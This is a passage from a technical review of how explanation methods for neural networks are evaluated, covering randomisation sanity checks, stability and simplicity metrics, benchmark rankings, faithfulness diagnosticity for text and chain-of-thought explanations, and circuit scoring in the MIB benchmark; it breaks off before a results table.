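One test replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time, leaving the others intact. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels (theirs reached over 95% training accuracy) but can only guess on new images.

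They scrambled the weights of Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and of small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The shuffled-label test used only the small networks. They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, by comparing edge directions, and by SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
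|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit is still marked |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM's pass is somewhat uncertain, because on Inception its SSIM stayed high, close to that of guided backpropagation.

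They also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those from some of the methods, especially guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues attributed part of this similarity to network architecture. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, even if the weights are random.

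Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a fuller explanation for guided backpropagation. A ReLU is active when its weight vector points partly towards the input. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, so it adds up only such vectors. With enough random units, the components perpendicular to the input cancel and the sum points along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer, where the map is approximately a copy of the input image. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses a related problem in some versions of LRP, which multiply long chains of nonnegative matrices. These chains converge to a matrix that turns every signal into a multiple of the same pattern, so the signal from the output hardly affects the map.

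Gradient times input passes the weight randomization test with a small change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) keeps a pixel in a class's map only if no other class gives that pixel a more extreme score of the same sign. When the weights are randomized, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is about equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so the map for any one class is almost blank.

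### Other reasons for failing

Two of the inventors of integrated gradients objected to the way the maps were compared. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, were answering an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which used rank correlation without signs. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, and integrated gradients starting from a black image gives all of them zero, whatever the weights. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation is approximately

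3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.8 this is 0.98, so two unrelated maps appear almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by the image, since two random vectors multiplied by the same digit correlated at 0.42. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

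The kind of input matters too. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the change in input. On Inception, leaving it out cut the SSIM after scrambling almost in half. On BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, the typical similarity was near zero either way. They suggest this is because positive and negative values cancel when the method adds up the many numbers that represent each word.

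Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A digit image contains only the digit, so a correct map marks it, and a random network's map may well mark it too. They therefore built tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, so they did not measure the method's reliability, but their examples show that it can respond to what a network has learned.

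The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, gave points for visible changes in the maps of three object detectors. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation drops signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method behaves like the ordinary gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps that raised their SSIM.

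A more basic objection is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) adds that strong activations tend to remain influential under random weights. By the paper's theorem, if one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is about 3%. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer, so scrambling that layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged, in which case the explanation should not change much either.

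The similarity between noisy explanations can fall to almost zero, because SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is near zero for unrelated noise. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their four measures, the average similarity between gradient maps and random noise was within 0.002 of zero on each. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would therefore get a nearly perfect score, even though its maps would be meaningless. This probably inflates the gradient's score, since its values in deep networks resemble noise.

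Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a removal test that blurred patches of the image. Some of these researchers helped invent LRP, and removal tests have their own faults, but the argument about noise does not depend on this comparison. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether scrambling affects an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

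Even this yes-or-no answer can depend on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after complete scrambling, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but opposite rankings. The answer can also depend on the scrambling procedure. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 after scrambling one particular layer on its own, much higher than after cumulative scrambling.

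### The revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions. One, the smooth version, averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them and scrambles the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods scored worse on this version, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

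The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and replaces the similarity measure with

score = (ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's explanation should be more disordered, so a positive score is good. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked just above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

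Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves, from 0 to 1, on how well they ignored small disturbances and reacted to large ones. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but every score lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The efficient version also misses changes in position, because a histogram does not record where the values are. If scrambling moved all the marked pixels to the other side of the image, the score would be 0, as if the map had not changed.

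The explanations from all ten methods changed at least slightly when the network was scrambled, so Hedström and colleagues count every method as passing the yes-or-no test. This makes the test very lenient unless the tester also sets a minimum change. Researchers still use the older test to compare methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to top-down scrambling, but treats lower similarity between explanations before and after scrambling as evidence that one setting of its method depends more on the network than another.

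### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, also proposed maximum sensitivity, which measures the largest change in the explanation under small changes to the input. The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input.

maximum sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ for x′ within distance r of x

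local Lipschitz estimate = largest ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ for x′ within distance r of x

The double bars mean the length of a list of differences. Lower maximum sensitivity is better. Software often divides it by the length of the original attribution so that the attribution's scale doesn't matter. Testers usually try only a few random neighbours (Kokhlikyan and colleagues used five), so they may miss the one that changes the attribution most.

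A map with the same value at every pixel for every image scores a perfect 0 on both measures. A correct explanation can score badly, as the three-feature model f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃ shows. The inputs (0.5, 0.49, 1) and (0.5, 0.51, 1) lie on either side of the bend at x₁ + x₂ = 1. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.2) at the first and (0, 0, 0.2) at the second, a change of 1.41 for a step of 0.02, so the ratio is 71. Integrated gradients from zero gives about (0.50, 0.49, 0.2) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.2), a ratio of only 0.8. The gradient is unstable because small changes in x₁ stop affecting the output past the bend.

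Stability scores may not distinguish a trained network from one whose layers have been scrambled. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the maximum sensitivity of integrated gradients on Inception was 0.289 before scrambling and 0.318 after they had scrambled every layer, with a peak of 0.453 partway through. On BERT it fell from 0.330 to 0.281 after they had scrambled nearly all the layers, so the explanations became slightly more stable as the model lost what it had learned.

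Smoothing an explanation can make it more stable but less accurate. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) calls this a trade-off between stability and fidelity. SmoothGrad's average is, in effect, the gradient of a blurred version of the network. Near the bend in the three-feature model, with enough noise, SmoothGrad would give x₁ an average gradient of about 0.5 on both sides, although the true gradient is 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

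If an explanation changes when neither the model nor the input has changed, the explanation method is the cause. LIME and sampled Shapley values use random samples, so two runs on the same loan application can give different reasons, and a tester can measure this error by repeating the run. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics, describes a related test that shifts the inputs and adjusts the network so that its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a network computes 2x, and the tester adds 1 to the input and changes the network to compute 2(x − 1). An input of 3 becomes 4 and the output is still 6, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 8. The review treats any such change as unwanted, though here it also reflects that zero now stands for a different input.

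Users can use a stability score to judge how far an explanation extends to similar cases. If a difference of a few pounds in income would change the reasons given for refusing an applicant, the applicant should know that, even if the reasons are correct.

### Simplicity

Simplicity metrics measure how few features an explanation relies on. Sparsity counts the features that get no credit, and the complexity score of Bhatt and colleagues is the entropy of the features' shares of the credit.

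sparsity = features with zero attribution ÷ all features

complexity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, where Pᵢ = |Φᵢ| / (|Φ₁| + … + |Φₙ|)

A simple explanation has high sparsity and low complexity. An explanation that marks a single pixel has a complexity of 0, the best possible, even if someone picked the pixel at random. In the three-feature model, (0, 0, 0.2) has a complexity of 0 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) has 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. The attribution (1, 0, 0), which none of the methods gives for this model, also scores 0. If a network averages 100 equally bright pixels, an attribution that correctly gives them equal credit has a complexity of 4.61, the worst possible for 100 features.

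This entropy differs from the histogram entropy used in the efficient randomisation test. A map with the same value everywhere has the highest possible complexity, because every pixel gets an equal share of the credit, but its histogram entropy is 0, because all the values fall into one bin. If a paper reports "entropy" without a formula, a low score could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

Anyone can make an attribution simpler by deleting its smallest values, so sparsity may reflect a display setting more than the explanation method. Simplicity scores are still useful for choosing between two explanations that are about equally faithful, or for showing how much a shortened explanation leaves out. Experiments with people are needed to test whether shorter explanations help them predict a model's output.

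### Grounds for rejecting a method

Of the three criteria, only dependence on the model can rule out a method for explaining what a network has learned. If two networks respond to different parts of an image and a method returns the same map for both, the map is wrong about at least one of them. The formulas for stability and simplicity do not measure the model's behaviour, so a perfectly accurate explanation can score poorly on either. The exception is when an explanation changes although the model and input have not.

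*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which tests a way of reading concepts from a model's neurons, similarly divides its checks into two groups. Two checks against random baselines can rule out a reading, while seven others, on matters such as prompt length, only restrict its use. Researchers can also compare SAEs against a random baseline by training one on a network with random weights.

Passing the randomisation tests does not establish that a method is right, and Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. A failure is convincing only if the scrambling changed what the network responds to, the comparison kept the signs where the method uses them, and the task is one where a correct map would look different. The 2018 experiments on digits did not meet the last condition, so the espresso and baboon examples are a fairer test of guided backpropagation.

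## Do the metrics agree, and which methods do the large benchmarks favour?

The four-feature example proved that faithfulness metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. Benchmarks that apply many metrics to the same explanations can show how often this happens on real networks. *Unifying VXAI* collected 362 publications that introduce or use metrics and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard for choosing among them.

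### Twenty metrics on the same explanations

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark with 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six stability and three simplicity. The benchmark covers ordinary images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. Each type of data has three datasets and three networks. The study produced 326,790 attribution maps and 378,000 scores.

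The metrics have different units, so an average of raw scores would mean little. Klein and colleagues standardised the scores, took the median for each combination of dataset and network, averaged these medians, and ranked the methods on each metric separately. A method's result on a criterion is its mean rank over the metrics for that criterion. They report this with the standard deviation of the ranks, which is larger when the metrics disagree more. The table gives the leader on each criterion, with its mean rank in brackets.

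| Data | Faithfulness | Stability | Simplicity | Places of Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 17 methods | DeepLIFT SHAP (4.8) | Expected Gradients (4.2) | LRP (1.0) | 2nd, 1st, 17th |
| Volumes, 17 methods | Gradient times input (5.8) | Attention rollout (5.0) | LRP (1.7) | 4th, 2nd, 7th |
| Point clouds, 14 methods | LIME (5.2) | LRP attention (2.8) | DeepLIFT (1.3) | 8th, 8th, 11th |

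Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many starting inputs drawn from a dataset, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. Attention rollout and LRP attention work only on transformers, because they combine attention weights from the network's layers.

Klein and colleagues report that Expected Gradients is consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability, and recommend it as a first choice. Their results support this for images and volumes but not for point clouds, where it ranks in the middle on both criteria. It also ranks last for simplicity on images, but they distrust that result because the three simplicity metrics treat every pixel separately. A compact Grad-CAM blob therefore counts as more complex than a few scattered pixels, although most people would probably find the blob easier to read.

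The faithfulness metrics disagreed a great deal. In a test of 14 methods on a ResNet-50, a method's rank varied across these metrics with an average standard deviation of 3.35 places, compared with about 4 for random ranks. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random ranks would. On images, the faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of cases, the stability metrics in 40% and the simplicity metrics in all of them. The faithfulness metrics agreed on the rank of Expected Gradients in every setting, but never on the rank of occlusion.

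ROAR showed a large gain for VarGrad, but in LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad substantially improved faithfulness. This fits the suspicion that the shape of the masks produced part of the gain in ROAR.

### Other benchmarks

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied six faithfulness metrics to image and text models. Klein and colleagues wanted to replace the common practice of averaging normalised scores over a few metrics, and they cite *M4* as an example of it.

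In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods with 14 metrics on eight image datasets. They found that the metrics measured different properties and that results on one dataset often failed to carry over to another, even for the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues. On some datasets, DeepLIFT SHAP did not beat plain DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise users to run the metrics on their own model and data rather than rely on a published ranking.

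Meta-Rank tries to produce a general ranking anyway. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset. They removed pixels from most to least important and then in the opposite order, for 26 test cases in all. For each pair of methods they calculated the share p of cases that one of them won, and converted it to a difference in score:

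score of A − score of B = log( p / (1 − p) )

Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, came last with −3.97. Gradient times input has only a slight lead over integrated gradients, winning about 56% of cases if the scores use the natural logarithm.

The rankings behind this list varied widely. Duan and colleagues called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. Rankings met this threshold in 2 of 18 comparisons when the network changed, in 5 of 18 when the dataset changed, and in none when the removal order was reversed. The threshold is demanding for eight methods, since swapping two methods three places apart in otherwise identical rankings lowers the correlation to 0.79. Rankings changed much less between training stages of the same network.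 Using ROAD's harder-to-recognise fill instead of plain removal did not make the rankings consistent across four cases.

Klein and colleagues, by contrast, found that methods usually kept their rankings across datasets and networks, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. One likely reason is that LATEC combines several metrics for each criterion, which evens out some of the variation, while each Meta-Rank case uses only one. Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of cases will also neutralise the bias from unfamiliar altered images. That works only if the bias differs from case to case. If plain removal favours the same methods in every case, adding cases makes the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting the bias.

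*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a language model trained to classify film reviews. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, integrated gradients had the best simplicity scores, and SHAP agreed best with the words people marked as evidence.

### Do attributions need a generative model?

Several recent versions of integrated gradients use a generative model to replace the black starting image with one found for each input, and the straight path with a curved one. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separate these two changes in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*

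They used two generators, PixelDiT and an older diffusion model, with three datasets and two classifiers. Each row of the table compares a simpler method with a more elaborate one in 48 tests per generator. The figures are the numbers of tests in which the simpler method was significantly better, showed no detectable difference, or was significantly worse.

| Simpler method | More elaborate method | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
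|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the same two images | Curved path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Straight line from another input's starting image | Straight line from the input's own starting image | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Straight line from random noise | Curved path | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

Kavak and Wachinger conclude that attributions need neither the curved path nor the matched starting image. The evidence is consistent on matching but mixed on curvature, because with PixelDiT the curved path did better slightly more often than the straight one. The last row is the most useful for choosing a method, since random noise requires no generator and still did at least as well in nearly every test.

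Their own method, Expected Gaussian IG, averages integrated gradients over 16 starting images of random noise. It came first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics and second on the other two, but it used 16 times as many gradient steps as the standard methods. With a single noise image and the usual 100 steps, it beat all the methods from earlier work on only two of the nine metrics.

The replacement value may also have helped Expected Gaussian IG. The removal tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey on ImageNet, and the method's noise is centred on mid-grey. Integrated gradients starting from a black image lacks this match. Even so, Expected Gaussian IG, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP all average over many starting inputs and all do well on images, so there is better support for averaging over starting inputs than for any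 one of the three methods.

Guided backpropagation did badly in this comparison for a different reason. Its maps for the correct class and for a random other class had an average similarity of 0.98, so they hardly depended on the output they were supposed to explain. The pixel with the highest attribution still fell on the object in 84% of images, so a benchmark based only on object outlines would not have revealed the problem.

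The next table brings the results together. The 2024 benchmarks are marked as history.

| Benchmark | Methods, models and metrics | Leader | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Image classifiers on 8 datasets; 14 metrics | No overall leader | No, it changed with the dataset |
| Meta-Rank, 2024 (history) | 8 methods; 6 convolutional networks on 4 datasets; removal in two orders | Gradient times input | Rarely across networks or datasets |
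| LATEC, 2024 (history) | 17 methods; 9 networks' designs on 9 datasets; 20 metrics | Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on images | Usually across networks and datasets, but not across types of data |
| EvalxNLP, 2025 | 8 methods; 1 language model on 1 dataset; 9 metrics | A different method for each criterion | Not tested |
| Kavak and Wachinger, 2026 | 15 methods; 2 classifiers on 3 datasets; 9 metrics | Expected Gaussian IG | It beat a control with equal computation in 40 of 48 tests |

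### Reliability and agreement

A method's top ranking means little if the metrics are poor. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) borrows two concepts from psychological testing. Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability is how consistent its results are. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, a metric that always ranked an edge detector first would be perfectly reliable but invalid, because an edge detector's output does not depend on the network being explained.

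In its simplest form, reliability means getting the same result on repetition. Many metrics pass this trivially, because the same formula applied to the same map gives the same number. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, therefore treated each image as a separate examiner who ranks the same methods, and asked how far the examiners agreed. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

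α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, and the highest alpha for any metric was 0.48. Without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually steady, the highest alpha was 0.37.

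A low alpha can occur even when the metric is sound, because one method may be better on some images and another on others. But it does mean that a method's average score is a weak guide to the quality of any single explanation. A doctor looking at one scan needs a good explanation of that scan, and the method with the best average score may not provide the best one.

If two metrics are meant to measure the same thing, their scores should rise and fall together. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, removing the most important pixels first ranked the methods in roughly the opposite order to removing the least important first. The edge detector had one of the best scores in the second test. It gives low values to plain areas of sky or wall, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the network needs.

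Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and dataset, and say their results show only that metrics can be unreliable. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 metrics more widely in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They used nine real methods and three dummy maps that ignore the network: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They called two metrics potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9, meaning that the metrics ranked more than about 95% of pairs in the same order.

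| Pair of metrics | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The first pair measures simplicity and the second measures stability. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings. For several of them, changing only the replacement colour substantially changed the ranking. The correlation between two versions of the deletion metric sometimes fell below 0.2. Selectivity, which removes whole patches, was the exception, and the correlation between its versions stayed above 0.85.

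The dummy maps should rank last on faithfulness, but no faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three last. One metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. This result is weaker evidence against the metric than it seems, because objects are often in the centre and the blob may cover pixels the network uses. That doesn't explain why both deletion and selectivity ranked random noise well on ResNet-50.

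### Why an average is not neutral

A benchmark that averages over metrics still gives some properties more weight than others by default. If it includes both sparseness and complexity, it counts nearly the same measurement twice.

In LATEC, the published ranks on volume data for faithfulness correlation and two similar metrics are identical for all 17 methods. The three metrics differ considerably on images, so this may be an error in the table. Either way, the average faithfulness rank counts one ranking three times. LRP attention is first in that ranking and second for faithfulness overall, with a mean rank of 6.2. If the ranking is counted only once, LRP attention drops to fifth with a mean rank of 7.3, and DeepLIFT rises from fifth to second.

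Weights matter just as much when metrics are not duplicates. Klein and colleagues keep the three criteria separate, but a user who wants one winner has to combine them. On images, DeepLIFT SHAP ranks first and Expected Gradients second if all 20 metrics have equal weight. If the three criteria have equal weight instead, DeepLIFT ranks first, just ahead of integrated gradients, and Expected Gradients drops to tenth.

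Both calculations involve a judgement about how much each criterion matters. If every metric has equal weight, faithfulness counts for 55% of the result because researchers have proposed more ways to measure it. Weighting the criteria equally instead makes simplicity as important as faithfulness, although Klein and colleagues doubt that their simplicity metrics work on large images. Someone auditing a model might reasonably give simplicity no weight. It is better to choose the weights for a stated purpose and check whether other weights would change which method wins.

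### Telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

Agreement between metrics can't show that any of them is right. A more direct check gives a metric two explanations, one known to be more faithful, and records whether it gets the higher score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called the result diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the more faithful explanation gets the better score

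They had no explanations that were certain to be faithful, so they paired attributions from real methods with random numbers. They proved that if the real method's attribution is the more faithful one in each pair with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. The table gives averages over three text datasets for BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN).

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per explanation |
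|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adding words, least important first) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and took little computation. The metric in the last row looks far worse than guessing because its formula counts ties as failures. The two explanations usually tie because the metric records only whether the answer changes, and removing one word rarely changes it.

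Zhao and Aletras object that both metrics remove whole words, and that a model is unlikely to process the altered sentence as it did the original. Beating random numbers is also easier than choosing between two plausible explanations, which is what users need a metric to do.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, designed a harder test, Causal Diagnosticity, for explanations in words. They edit a language model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer. Suppose one version is edited to have Berlin as the capital of France and the other to have London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no. "Because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first version but not to the second, though it is as fluent and as false as "Because London is the capital".

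In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. They used two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Most of the metrics apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if this barely affects the answer.
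- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which counts as unfaithful if the answer does change.
- CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation.

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then Gemma. Chance is 0.5 if there are no ties.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
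| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

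Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cells, significantly so in five, but its best score was only 0.609. No metric significantly beat chance on multi-step reasoning. Using larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the four metrics tested with them.

Two metrics for explanations written after the answer, simulatability and a word-insertion test, scored close to zero. The word-insertion test adds a random word to the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Both metrics are all-or-nothing, so ties are the likely cause here too. In the fact-checking task on Qwen, a yes-or-no version of early answering scored 0.030, while the version that measures how much the model's confidence changes scored 0.752. A fairer formula would count a tie as half a success.

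The test also depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in the fact-checking task, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the 0.939 for CC-SHAP is weak evidence in its favour. Fact-checking gives the most trustworthy results, and there the filler-token metric ranked the faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs on Qwen but only 28% on Gemma, so validating it on Qwen would have been badly misleading about how it performs on Gemma.

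## Comparing methods that look inside language models

Most of the tests so far change a model's input and record the effect on its output. Some explanations of language models identify internal parts, such as the connections in a circuit or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which a tester can change directly while the model runs. Such an explanation also makes a stronger claim, because it is wrong if it identifies the wrong parts, even when it predicts every output correctly.

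Choosing a replacement value is still a problem. If a tester sets an internal part to zero, the later layers may get a signal they never received in training, much as a grey square is unlike the images an image network was trained on.

### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), take the replacement values from the model itself, a technique called activation patching. One of their tasks is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary. Suppose a second, counterfactual sentence has Mary giving the apple, so the right answer is John. The test of a circuit then works as follows:

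1. Run the model on the counterfactual sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace everything outside the circuit with the saved activations.
3. Compare the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John".

If the circuit is responsible for the behavior, the model still gives Mary the higher probability. Each replacement is a value the model produces when it runs on a sentence, but the mixture of values from two sentences may never occur in an ordinary run. The choice of counterfactual also defines the task. If the second sentence had a random name in place of Mary, the test would measure whether the circuit can distinguish Mary from a random name, and a different circuit might pass.

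The basic score is the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the raw scores of the two answers, and "nothing" is the model with every part patched. Suppose Mary scores 4 higher than John in the whole model, 4 lower in the fully patched model, and 2 higher in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that lower the right answer's score relative to the other answer's.

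Most methods score every connection and leave the user to decide how many to keep, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve in two ways.

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between the curve and 1

A high CPR means the method finds the parts that help the model do the task. A CMD of 0 means the circuits match the model's behavior, including the effects of any parts that hurt its performance. If faithfulness is 1.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy, but CMD is 0.5.

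The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Besides the task with names, there are two-digit sums, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of method:

- Exact patching replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, which takes a separate run for each connection.
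- Attribution patching estimates this effect as the gradient times the change in activation, the same linear approximation as gradient times input. Two variants average the gradient over five steps, as integrated gradients does, either between the two inputs or between the two sets of activations.
- Mask optimisation learns which connections to keep, considering them all together, and tries to preserve the model's behaviour with as few as possible.
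- Information flow routes compare the vectors that parts send and receive, without changing anything.

Every column in the table except the first gives CMD, where lower is better. The first column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often a connection in that circuit scores higher than one outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

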